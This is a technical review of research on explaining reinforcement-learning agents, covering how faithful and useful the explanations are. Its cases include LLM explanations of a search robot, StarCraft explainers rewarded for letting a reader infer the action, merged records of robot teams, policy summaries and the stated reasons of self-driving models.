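The decision path made GPT-4's explanations much more accurate about the situation. Zhang and colleagues found hallucination rates of 0% to 15% with the path, depending on the robot and situation, and 12% to 60% with no information about behavior. Giving GPT-4 examples of past moves sometimes led to more hallucination than giving it no behavior information. For the fixed robot, the rates were 57% and 30%, apparently because GPT-4 became more cautious when it had less information.

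The researchers found no significant correlation between hallucinations and prediction accuracy, although they had expected fewer hallucinations to go with better predictions. This is plausible because an explanation can get a room number wrong and still convey that the robot is exploring, or describe every room correctly but attribute the wrong strategy to the robot.

In the second 2023 study, about half of the state-based explanations contained a hallucinated fact or faulty reasoning, but people liked those about as much as the rest. In the 2025 study, participants were asked to mark anything false or illogical, and there was no significant link between the errors they marked and the actual errors.

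The 2025 paper concludes from this that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, which is a little strong. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, meaning that people were somewhat more likely to mark an explanation that contained an error, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10. The data are compatible both with people having no ability to spot errors and with them being fairly good at it. The study does establish that nobody should count on readers to catch mistakes, particularly since these participants were looking for them and had the map on screen.

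A related experiment found that explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Readers who feel more confident have less reason to look for errors.

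### What the tree can and can't vouch for

Zhang and colleagues write that the path contains rules the agent "may" have reasoned with, because the tree only approximates the agent. Training rewards the tree only for choosing the same actions as the agent. Suppose a network sends the engineer towards unexplored rooms, and in the training runs those rooms are nearly always to the east. The tree might learn to send the engineer east whenever the engineer is in the first column. It would agree with the network almost every time, but the explanation would be grounded without being faithful.

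The 2025 paper acknowledges that its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, but argues that they only need to be faithful enough to be useful. People get by with rough ideas of what other people and pets are thinking. This argument works well when the user wants to predict a robot's moves, which the study tested. As with the Frogger rationales, it is much weaker when the user wants to repair the robot.

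An intervention test could show whether a rule on the path affected the move, for example by marking an unexplored room as explored and running the original policy again. The researchers don't report such a test.

Size is another limit. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that trees and rule sets tend to grow large when they copy complicated behavior, which makes them harder to interpret. A language model can condense a long path, but it has to choose which rules to mention, and nothing in the path marks the important ones. The method also needs inputs made up of separate facts, like the map, so it can't work directly from camera images, where a question about a single pixel would mean nothing.

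Some robots can be explained without approximation because a readable structure already controls them. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) builds its explanations from a robot's behavior tree, a structure of conditions and tasks that engineers write to decide what the robot does. Faithful explanations are much easier to produce this way because they don't rely on a copy that might differ from the original, but the approach doesn't help with neural networks.

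### Do newer models still assume the obvious strategy?

Most of the explanations in these experiments came from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. No published study appears to have repeated the ambiguous-move test with a current model. Two papers from 2026 are relevant to whether the problem has gone away.

In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 to explain why trained agents had failed. One task was Lunar Lander, a well-known test in which a spacecraft must land gently. In one version, the researchers removed the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the spacecraft. Hiding the name should have made little difference to a model that was working from the record of the flight.

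Without the game's name, GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's explanations were less correct, though more concise and no less helpful, while DeepSeek-R1's were more correct. The researchers think the first two models had been relying partly on what they remembered about the game. The results are weak evidence that a more capable model can still describe what usually happens instead of what actually happened, because the differences were modest and GPT-5 scored the explanations, including its own.

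They also found that adding the game's full documentation to the prompt made explanations worse overall. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were slightly less correct with it. This is a reason to test the remedy of adding the robots' map to the decision path before relying on it, although the two additions differ.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, grade the claims in a language model's explanations automatically, without human judges. They reason that any explanation of a move relies on claims about the environment, such as that an action is poor or that a position is a dead end. In a small enough environment, a program called a model checker can determine exactly whether those claims are true.

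For an action $a$ in state $s$, the model checker finds the best achievable probability of reaching the goal,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of ending up in state $s'$ and $V(s')$ is the best chance of success from there. As an invented example, take a robot on ice. Going right has an 80% chance of reaching a square with a 0.9 chance of success and a 20% chance of a fatal fall, so its value is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Going down always reaches a square with a 0.75 chance. Down is better, and an explainer that says the robot should have gone right is wrong, however sensible that sounds. The calculation includes everything that could happen later, so it can check claims about distant consequences that a reader looking at one move can't.

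Across seven small environments, the reasoning model Qwen3.5 got 85% of the questions right and Gemma 4 31B got 70%. Random answers scored 51%, and the tiny Gemma 3 1B scored 43%. The hardest questions asked for the dead ends in a group of states. Qwen3.5 was nearly perfect on two classic puzzles, the river crossing with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage (99%) and measuring water with jugs (98%), but scored only 59% on a job-scheduling task. Qwen3.5 may have seen the puzzles many times in training, though the scheduling task also involves chance and may be harder.

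Gross and Spieker argue that a model has to pass such tests before it can explain any policy faithfully, but that doesn't quite hold for the search robot. GPT-4 failed there because it expected the robot to do the sensible thing, not because it misunderstood the site. A model with a perfect score on questions about the best action could make the same mistake. The method can also check claims about what a particular policy will do, which would be a closer test, but the experiments covered only the best possible behavior.

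*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) checks the explanation instead of the model that wrote it. It works in the opposite direction from the decision tree, starting with a written explanation, extracting rules from it, and assessing whether they are correct. For the engineer, "it heads for the nearest rubble" would become a rule that one could compare with its recorded moves. A search robot would soon violate this rule by walking past rubble. The comparison could catch the error that both GPT-4 and its readers made, but only if it included more than the one ambiguous move.

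This suggests explaining the overall strategy first, then single moves as instances of it. SySLLM, a system by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, uses a language model to summarize an agent's overall strategy, because users who see examples of individual behavior are left to guess the agent's intent. *BXRL* (2026) proposes explaining recurring patterns of behavior, a level between single actions and the whole policy. "It visits every room before clearing rubble" is such a pattern and would explain the move east better than any fact about room (2, 0). *BXRL* calls it an open question whether such explanations improve people's understanding.

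## StarCraft battles: training explanations so that a reader can infer the action

In the search and rescue study, people read finished explanations and predicted the robot's next move. Yang and colleagues use a similar test as a training reward. Their explainer is a language model that is not given the action it explains, and its reward is higher the more its text helps another language model infer that action. They tried the method on StarCraft battles, household robots, and multiple-choice questions, and presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

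### What each unit sees

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of test battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Each unit can see to a distance of 9 and shoot to a distance of 6. It observes the position, health and type of the units within sight, but it can't distinguish a dead teammate from one that is out of sight, because neither appears in its observations.

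The battles in the explanation study have five allies and six enemies, which fits a map where five marines fight six. Each unit has 12 possible actions: four movement directions, stopping, attacking any one of the six enemies, and a placeholder for dead units.

Yang and colleagues trained the units with MAPPO, a method that *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found to work well on nearly all of these maps. MAPPO can use global information during training to estimate how well the team is doing, but each unit has to act on its own observations in battle.

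### What the explainer sees

The paper's main text describes the explainer's input only as a history of states and actions, but the appendix specifies four consecutive records from one unit. Each record lists the allies and enemies the unit could see, its own health, and the action it took, except that the last record omits the action. The explainer therefore receives only local observations, not the global state. It cannot attribute an action to an enemy beyond the unit's sight, whereas the complete-view Frogger explainer could attribute one to a truck outside the frog's window.

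The explainer's information still doesn't quite match the unit's. The records include weapon cooldowns (the time before a unit can fire again), which the benchmark's standard setup includes in the global state but not in a unit's observation. Unless Yang and colleagues changed that setup, the explainer can cite a fact the unit never had. For example, one of their printed explanations lists "no weapon cooldowns" among the circumstances of a move north.

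Four steps of records can also leave out the reason for an action. For example, a unit might see an enemy to the north, retreat out of sight to regroup, and go back six steps later. If its policy retains information about the enemy, the unit goes back because of that enemy, but none of the four records includes it.

This may not happen often, because little is hidden in these battles. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) note in *SMACv2* that the units' wide fields of view overlap, so most units see most of what matters. They also trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's number, and these did well on many of the maps. On such a map, "it is step 12" could be a complete and faithful explanation. The map with five marines against six is one of four where these policies failed, so a good policy there has to respond to what it sees.

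### Rewarding each sentence

Training starts with the explainer reading the four records, $c$, and writing sentences $s_1, \dots, s_K$. A second language model, the proxy, then reads the records and the first $k$ sentences, followed by the words "Therefore, the missing action is". The system converts the proxy's scores for the 12 possible continuations into probabilities. If $a^*$ is the action the unit really took, the reward for sentence $k$ is

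$$r_k = p(a^* \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_k) - p(a^* \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}).$$

Suppose a unit attacked enemy 2, and the proxy, using only the records, gave that action a probability of 0.20. The sentences and probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | Probability of "attack enemy 2" afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is at full health. | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Enemy 2 is in range and almost dead. | 0.65 | +0.40 |
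| Moving back would keep the team together. | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The rewards add up to 0.35, which is the final probability minus the starting one. Scoring each sentence separately lets the explainer learn which ones helped. A sentence like "The unit is seeking a tactical advantage" would fit all 12 actions, so its reward would be roughly zero.

The explainer cannot see the true action, but it can guess the action and state its guess. The prompt encourages this with its request for an analysis "for the missing Action prediction".

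### Smoothing the proxy's judgments

The proxy sometimes predicts the wrong action from a good explanation. According to the explanation in one printed example, the unit attacked enemy 0 and its last action continued that attack. This was correct, but the proxy gave enemy 0 a probability of only 0.11, compared with 0.28 for enemy 2. Rewards based on that prediction would penalize the explainer for a correct explanation.

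To reduce such errors, Yang and colleagues add a rectified flow model, a kind of network that people more often use to generate images. It learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Here the data are lists of 12 probabilities, taken only from cases where the proxy ranked the true action first. If $z_0$ is a list of random numbers and $z_1$ is one of those lists of probabilities, the points on the straight line between them are

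$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network $\varphi$ learns which way to move from each point by minimizing the average of

$$\lVert (z_1 - z_0) - \varphi(t, z_t) \rVert^2.$$

After training, the flow model turns fresh noise into a list of probabilities in a few steps. An attention layer connects it to a language model's internal representation of the records and the explanation, so the probabilities depend on the explanation's content. For the misread explanation above, the flow model gave enemy 0 a probability of 0.33 and ranked it first. The system uses these smoothed probabilities in the reward formula.

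In the 2025 version of the paper, readers inferred 73.8% of StarCraft actions from the finished explainer's text, compared with 57.8% without the flow model.

The theoretical argument for the flow model is much weaker. Yang and colleagues treat the proxy's judgments as human judgments plus random noise of size $\sigma_r$, and try to prove that the flow model gets closer to the human ones. When they bound the flow model's error, they set the distance between the proxy's judgments and the human ones to zero, because the noise averages out. But when they bound the error without a flow model, they set the same distance to $\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_r$ (for 12 actions). The distance can't be zero, because errors that average zero still have a positive average size. With $\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_r$ in both places, the bound for the flow model is no better than the bound without it.

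The assumption of random noise is also optimistic, because a language model's predictions may be consistently biased, as GPT-4's were about the search robot. A proxy that always predicts that units will shoot the weakest enemy would reward explanations that match that prediction.

### The StarCraft results

In the revised paper, a language model reading the full method's explanations inferred the right action in 76.4% of cases. Random guessing among 12 actions would be right 8.3% of the time.

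| Explainer | Actions inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Trained with the flow model's rewards | 76.4% |
| The same, with the stated action masked | 74.3% |
| Trained with KTO, which learns from explanations labeled good or bad | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example explanations) | 58.2% |
| o3-mini, with no training on these battles | 45.5% |

Masking the explainer's stated guess lowered the score by only two points, which suggests that the explanations didn't succeed mostly by stating the guess. But the rest of the text can still help reveal the action. The explanation of the move north also argues for "Choosing NORTH over EAST", so even with "north" hidden, a reader would still know at least that east was wrong.

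It is harder to tell how much the explanations helped, because the reader also had the four records. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures the gain over the usual baseline, the reader's accuracy without an explanation, and averages it separately for explanations that give away the answer and for those that don't. The StarCraft reward includes a baseline because it starts from the proxy's probability before it receives any sentences, but the accuracy table does not include one.

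This could matter a lot in a battle, where a unit that just fired at enemy 0 will often fire at it again. If a reader could infer 60% of actions from the records alone (an invented figure), the explanations would have added 16 points. Asking the reader to predict the action before seeing the explanation, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), would measure the actual accuracy from the records alone.

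### The right action with the wrong reason

Even a large gain would not make the explanations faithful. The explainer has no access to the policy's calculations or to the action. It predicts what the unit did and writes a case for that prediction. If $e$ is the explanation, then for a reader who already knew the policy's habits perfectly,

$$p(a \mid c, e) = p(a \mid c),$$

because the explanation contains nothing about this particular decision beyond what the records contain. It can still be useful to everyone else, since the explainer has learned something about how the policy usually behaves and can pass that on.

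For the move north, the reward training corrected the direction but left the reasons about as speculative as before. Before the training, the explanation supported a move east to realign the formation. Afterwards it correctly supported a move north, on the grounds that this might offer a better vantage point and perhaps "better cover or better line-of-sight". No enemy was in view and the records contain nothing about terrain, so the remarks about cover and line of sight have no basis in the explainer's input, although Yang and colleagues describe the improved version as having solid evidence.

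Units on this map start in the same positions every time, and the enemy follows a script. The policy may have learned only that going north at that point tends to win. An explanation about vantage points would earn the same reward as one describing what the policy learned if both led the reader to assign the same probability to "north".

The explainer first learned to imitate example explanations that also favor plausibility. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote them after it was given the correct answer and instructed to explain the reasoning without revealing that answer. Since o1-mini had no information about how the policy worked, it invented reasons for a known action, much as the Frogger players may have done when they spoke after moving.

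Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't analyze a policy's internal workings, but they argue that it "guarantees behavioral (functional) faithfulness", meaning that the explanations reproduce what the agent does. "Guarantees" is too strong, because nearly a quarter of the explanations lead the reader to the wrong action. Each of these probably justifies something the unit didn't do. A practical system could compare the inferred action with the real one and withhold the explanation when they differ, as the search and rescue system did when its decision tree disagreed with the robot. Even perfect prediction wouldn't show that an explanation gives the cause of an action. In the invented corridor described earlier, the green lamp predicted every turn without causing any.

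### Human readers and household robots

The human evaluation in the main text used mathematics questions. Forty-five people each answered a questionnaire with a few sample problems. They chose the answer that each explanation seemed to lead to, then picked the explanation that was most logical, easiest to follow and most useful for choosing an answer.

StarCraft battles are better suited to this training than mathematics problems. People can infer the answer to a mathematics problem from any correct derivation, even one unrelated to the model's own reasoning, but a marine's move north has no such derivation. Testing people on battles is feasible, since participants in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) predicted the behavior of a StarCraft II agent.

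The household test used 59 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated home where two to four robots with different skills have to cooperate. In one task, a robot switches on the television while another puts a keychain on the coffee table. Yang and colleagues trained on 70% of the tasks and measured the success rate on the rest. They conclude overall that their explanations allow more accurate predictions than those from competing training methods. But completing a task shows only that the text contained good advice about what to do next, not that it explained why a policy did something. The test set also had only about 18 tasks, so one more success would add more than five percentage points.

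### When inferability is a good reward

Training explanations so that a reader can infer the action is much better than training them to resemble human remarks, at least for someone who wants to anticipate an agent. A pleasant sentence that would suit any action gets no reward, and an explanation that suggests the wrong action loses reward however convincing it sounds. This approach also works for agents whose internals nobody can inspect.

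The method also doesn't need a human corpus like the one that 60 Frogger players recorded, but it does need o1-mini's synthetic examples. Without them, its accuracy in the StarCraft battles fell to 45.7%, still better than KTO's 38.1% under the same conditions.

A stricter reward would depend on whether the reader can predict what the agent would do if the observation changed. If the explanation is that the unit attacked enemy 2 because enemy 2 was nearly dead, the reader should expect a different target when enemy 2 is at full health. Running the policy on the altered observation would show whether that prediction was right, and an explainer that had invented the reason would often lose reward.

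In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained language models in roughly this way, rewarding written reasoning that let a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. Readers' accuracy rose by 35 points when the altered question removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points for more general alterations. A StarCraft battle has no planted hint, so the smaller gain may be a more realistic guide to what this training would achieve there.

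Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had more success with a narrower task. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behavior, and the skill carried over to kinds of prompts not used in training. Training the models to write open-ended explanations, which is closer to the StarCraft explainer's task, gave weaker and mixed results.

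## Robot teams: joining several local views into one account

*Latent Telepathy* (2026) opens with an example of two ground robots searching a building. One has turned a corner and can see an obstruction in the corridor ahead. The other is still behind the wall and about to enter that corridor. In the paper's simulated version, when the second robot had to choose a route, none of the 262,144 pixels in its camera image showed the hazard, while 89,475 pixels in the first robot's image did. Explaining the second robot's mistake would require facts from both views.

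*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) explains the behavior of robot teams in which each robot follows its own policy, acts on its own observations, and never sees the whole site. The paper's system summarizes which robots did which tasks and in what order, and answers users' questions in template sentences.

### Why separate records don't make a timeline

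The same researchers had already handled an easier case in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), which explains teams with a single joint policy. Such a policy chooses every robot's action from the combined state of all the robots. Each step in the team's record covers every robot, so the record already shows the order of events. To summarize the policy, the researchers built a simplified model of the team's behavior and looked for the most probable path from start to finish. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so they gave each step with probability $p$ a length of $-\log p$ and found the shortest path.

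In one example, a drone and a ground robot rescue a victim, two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the drone then fights a fire.

When robots act separately, each robot's record numbers only its own steps. Without a shared clock, the drone's sixth step could come before or after a ground robot's tenth. In *CHORUS* (2026), real robots lift baskets and hand over books without exchanging any information. Each works through short batches of actions at its own pace, so two robots can be on different batches at the same moment. Lining up their records by step number could therefore put events in the wrong order.

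Boggess and colleagues tested their method in simulators, which could presumably have logged the true times, so the missing clock is an assumption about real deployments. Even perfect timestamps could show only that one robot put out a fire two minutes before another checked the stairs, not whether that order mattered.

### Merging three records

The following invented example adds a fourth task, checking some stairs, to the scenario from 2022.

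| Robot | Tasks in its own record, in order |
|---|---|
| Drone | Rescue victim, fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | Remove obstacle, check stairs |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim, remove obstacle |

The algorithm first extracts these sequences from the robots' records, using rewards and changes of state to infer when a robot completed a task. It then creates a start node and goes through the robots one at a time, adding a node for each new task and labeling it with the robot's name. If a task already has a node, the algorithm adds the robot's name to that node. It also draws an arrow to each task from the robot's previous task, or from the start node if the task is the robot's first.

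The three records produce five arrows. One of them runs from the start to the obstacle, because that was ground robot 1's first task. This arrow is redundant, since the path from the start through the victim also leads to the obstacle. The algorithm removes it, which leaves

$$\text{start} \to \text{victim} \to \text{obstacle} \to \text{stairs}, \qquad \text{victim} \to \text{fire}.$$

This is a Hasse diagram, the standard way of drawing a partial order, in which some pairs of items have a definite order and others don't. It shows that the team rescued the victim before ground robot 1 checked the stairs, although no robot did both. Ground robot 2 links the two events because it helped with the victim and then with the obstacle. The method assumes that robots complete a joint task at the same moment, and it can align their records only at those moments.

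The diagram doesn't show whether the fire comes before or after the obstacle or the stairs, so three timelines fit, with the fire second, third or last.

In the 2022 scenario, however, the obstacle blocks access to the fire, so the ground robots had to remove it first. The diagram doesn't show this order because no robot did both tasks. The method can miss a dependency whenever one robot clears the way for another and the two share no task. Clearing the way for others is a common reason to use a team, and one of the test worlds centers on this, with agents opening doors so that others can get through.

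### What "correct" and "complete" mean

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram for a single run is correct and complete. Let $\text{trace}(i)$ be robot $i$'s sequence of tasks. For any path $\rho$ through the diagram, let $\rho^i$ be the tasks on that path that robot $i$ took part in. The diagram is correct if, for every path and every robot, $\rho^i$ is either empty or in the same order as in $\text{trace}(i)$. It is complete if, for every robot, $\rho^i = \text{trace}(i)$ on at least one path.

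In the example, the path through the victim, the obstacle and the stairs contains the full records of both ground robots, and the path through the victim and the fire contains the drone's. Each record still lies on a path after the algorithm removes redundant arrows, because it deletes an arrow only when another route connects the same two tasks.

The definitions of correctness and completeness compare the diagram with one robot's record at a time, so they guarantee less than their names suggest. A diagram with a made-up arrow from the fire to the stairs would still count as correct and complete, because no robot did both tasks. The algorithm never draws such an arrow, because it takes every arrow from some robot's record. Its orderings are therefore more trustworthy than the theorem alone implies.

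### Answering with "must" and "may"

The method for answering questions comes from *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017). Their system lets a robot describe its policy and answer questions from human coworkers, whether its controller uses hand-written rules or a neural network. To explain when the robot takes an action, the system collects the states in which the robot takes it, describes each state with true-or-false facts, and finds a short logical formula that covers them all. A template then turns the formula into a sentence.

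The Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds the formula by repeatedly merging descriptions that differ in only one fact. Suppose a robot checks the stairs when the obstacle is gone ($O$) and the fire is out ($F$), and also when the obstacle is gone and the fire is still burning. Then

$$(O \land F) \lor (O \land \lnot F) = O,$$

and the explanation needs to mention only the obstacle.

The work can grow exponentially with the number of facts, $n$. Boggess and colleagues give a limit of roughly $3^n / \ln n$. With three robots and six facts about each, $n$ is 18 and the limit is about 134 million. For a question about the victim, they keep only the two facts about the victim for each robot, which leaves six facts and reduces the limit to about 407. Someone has to tell the system in advance which facts are relevant to which task.

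Hayes and Shah's method can also produce an empty formula. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* tested the method on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill. The method produced no explanation for either task because the agents' records contained every combination of high and low readings, which left no condition to state.

For teams, Boggess and colleagues add a way to express uncertainty. To explain when certain robots do a task, the system finds the task in the diagram for each run and follows the arrows in both directions. It marks any task it can't reach this way as uncertain, because that task's order is unknown. When it looks for the formula, it treats uncertain tasks as completed to avoid missing a possible precondition. The template then uses "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

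In the example, the answer to "When does ground robot 1 check the stairs?" would be roughly "The victim must be rescued and the obstacle must be removed. The fire may also need to be fought."

To answer a "why not" question, the system compares the situation the user describes with the runs in which the robots completed the task, and reports what was missing. For example, if the robots had rescued the victim but done nothing else, the system would answer that they must remove the obstacle and may need to fight the fire.

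The system can answer "what" questions without a formula. It lists the tasks directly after the one in question as coming next, and adds the unordered ones with "may". After the victim, it would list the obstacle and the fire. It would leave out the stairs, which always come later but are two arrows away, so these answers also have a short horizon.

"Must" is often too strong, because the system's only evidence is the order in which things happened. The diagram would look the same whether ground robot 2 had to rescue the victim first or did so out of habit. HEX-RL's quest-level explanations had the same weakness. The "what" answers also pool many runs, so they list a task as something that *will* happen even if it came directly afterwards in only one run out of 100.

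Using these answers to explain what one robot did raises another problem. The answer about the stairs mentions the victim, but ground robot 1 didn't take part in the rescue and may never have seen it. The statement is true of the team, but the rescue may not have been among the robot's reasons. However, the diagram labels each task with the robots that did it, so a careful reader can work out which robots could have known what.

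### Tests on four simulated worlds

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds in which agents see one square in each direction, or up to four in the world with the doors. The table shows the largest version of each world and the number of conditions in the answer to a "when" question. The baseline applies Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and pools the answers.

| World | Robots | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Baseline conditions |
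|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The answers are much shorter than the baseline's, and the system produced each in under a second. But the warehouse answer has 153 conditions that may matter and none that must. It reflects the uncertainty accurately but would be useless to a warehouse manager. Boggess and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to highly asynchronous execution. Put more simply, the diagrams suggest that once two robots' records had separated, they never met again at a joint task. The diagrams averaged 20 nodes and 19 arrows, the fewest arrows that can connect 20 nodes.

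The summaries look far more compact than the baseline's, with 8 nodes instead of 534 for search and rescue. But this comparison favors the new method, because each of its diagrams covers one run while the baseline covers 100. At 8 nodes each, diagrams for 100 search-and-rescue runs would contain 800 nodes.

Someone who wants to know what a team generally does needs more than one run. The researchers suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. But in the search and rescue test, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so none was the most frequent. They point out that the diagrams had only six distinct arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe quite different plans.

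### What the answers helped people do

In the first user study, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline, which showed a separate flowchart for each robot. The difference was statistically significant.

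Instead of Hasse diagrams, the participants saw a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules in plain English, for the three most frequent plans. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from replacing a flowchart with sentences. Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness, even though they knew how well they had scored with each kind of summary. The researchers think people may have liked the familiar look of the flowcharts.

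The second study tested the template answers with 21 people. They did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question. The effect was very large, with an average improvement two to three times the standard deviation of the individual improvements. Participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust.

Part of the effect comes from how the questions were designed. In one printed example, the explanation lists what happens after robot 2 checks the stairs: two tasks that will follow and one that may. The participant then has to select every task that could follow. Someone with the new explanation can copy the answer from it, while the baseline never lists tasks that only *may* follow. This shows that people can understand and use "may", and that they do worse without it. The study didn't test the harder question of whether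 the answers would help an operator direct real robots.

### Summarizing one agent's whole policy

SySLLM also summarizes behavior over many steps, but it covers a single agent and uses a language model to write the summary. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025) run the agent for many episodes and use simple rules to turn each observation and action into an English caption, which might describe a locked door ahead and a key to the left. The captions describe only what the agent could see. The researchers then give all the captions to GPT-4 Turbo and ask it to describe the agent's recurring patterns, its efficiency and how it makes decisions.

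The 2026 version of *From Actions to Words* summarizes long records in pieces and then summarizes the summaries. It also generates several drafts and converts each draft $T_i$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(T_i)$, that represents its meaning. It measures how far each draft is from the average of all $K$ drafts,

$$d_i = \Big\lVert \phi(T_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi(T_j) \Big\rVert,$$

and keeps the one whose distance ranks in the middle. This avoids unusual drafts, but it can't remove an error that most of the drafts share.

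Three of the nine test agents had to find a key and open a door. One saw only a 3×3 window, and its summary described the agent as following the right-hand wall and reacting only to nearby objects. This fits the agent's narrow view, but GPT-4 Turbo may not have inferred it from behavior. The summary of an agent with a much wider view also described its decisions as heavily influenced by its "immediate field of vision" and recommended expanding it. The prompt asked the model to work out the agent's field of vision and its effect on the agent's decisions, so the model may have written something similar for any agent.

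To check SySLLM's summaries, graduate students with experience of training such agents watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of SySLLM's points, with half marks for partial matches. For one agent, every student who judged the summary rejected its claim that the agent frequently checked for walls. The students, like SySLLM, had seen only the agents' behavior, so their agreement is good evidence that a summary describes the behavior accurately but weak evidence about what produced the behavior.

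In the user study, 192 people compared the text with video clips of moments when the agent's choice of action mattered most, judged by the gap between its highest and lowest Q values. Most (75.5%) preferred the text. Participants then had to match a summary to one of three videos of different agents. Those who had the text and those who had the clips did not differ significantly in accuracy, though readers of the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent.

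Admoni and colleagues also quote participants who valued the text for explaining *why* the agent acted, but a description of a habit can easily sound like the reason for it. One participant believed they had identified "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. GPT-4 Turbo had no access to any code, and the agent was a neural network that may not contain such a rule.

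Boggess and colleagues suggest using language models to make their explanations clearer. This could work well if the model received the finished diagram, including which events have an unknown order. A model that received only the separate records would have to guess the timeline, and it would probably write a fluent account in which everything happened in sequence.

### What a summary can't tell you about one move

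A summary can describe a pattern that no single move reveals. "I turned right because there was a wall ahead" could be true of many agents, but only a record of many turns shows that this agent nearly always turns right. Likewise, no single robot's record shows that the team rescued the victim before anyone checked the stairs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) calls explanations of whole policies a less mature area and notes that notable events in a multi-agent setting may be widely dispersed. A rationale for one move could therefore miss nearly all of them.

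The summary is much less useful for explaining a particular move, especially an unusual one. The agent with the wider view opened the door in 93% of episodes, and its summary describes it as turning consistently towards the nearest key or door. A user investigating one of the failures would learn what the agent normally does, but the agent may have acted differently in that episode. Similarly, a Hasse diagram shows that ground robot 1 removed the obstacle and then checked the stairs, but not why it went around the left side of a pillar on the way, because the diagram omits moves between tasks.

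Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain a single action by searching for the smallest changes to the state that would make the agent choose differently. They also find the connected set of similar states where its choice stays the same. In an invented example, the short-sighted agent turns right at a wall while a key lies to its left, outside its 3×3 window. Removing the wall changes the action, but moving the key to other squares outside the window doesn't. These results would tell a user that the agent turned because of the wall and that the key had no influence. The summary's general remark about a limited field of vision can't establish that for this turn. Researchers have also used simulated what-if questions for cars.

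## Driving: testing whether a car's stated reason affects what it does

Some self-driving systems generate a short reason for what the car is about to do and then output the path it will take. A typical reason is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." In many designs, the part that plans the path receives this sentence as input, so the reason might affect the action. The Frogger explainers generated their sentences after the hop, so those sentences could not have affected it. In 2026, several research groups tested whether a driving model's stated reason affects the path.

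Earlier systems learned to caption a car's actions from reasons that human annotators wrote. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2018 dataset BDD-X as one source of such reasons.

### From camera images to a path

Engineers call the newer systems vision-language-action models. NVIDIA described a prominent one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A language model that accepts images writes the reason, and a second network, the decoder, gradually turns random noise into a path. A later version, Alpamayo 1.5, plans 6.4 seconds ahead.

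The Alpamayo models receive images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. They can't see a pedestrian behind a parked truck, and they have little access to the past. Chembu and colleagues, for example, give the models they test two seconds of images. Like the sign in the invented corridor, a road sign from a minute ago is unavailable to them.

The models also misread what is in view. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand. They counted a reason as reliable if it was true of the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. Fifty failed, and 43 of those included a claim that the images didn't support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as the lead vehicle. Reasons were reliable in 40 of the 52 cases about following another car, but in only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. Changing lanes depends on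 gaps and lane layouts, which are harder to work out from a few images.

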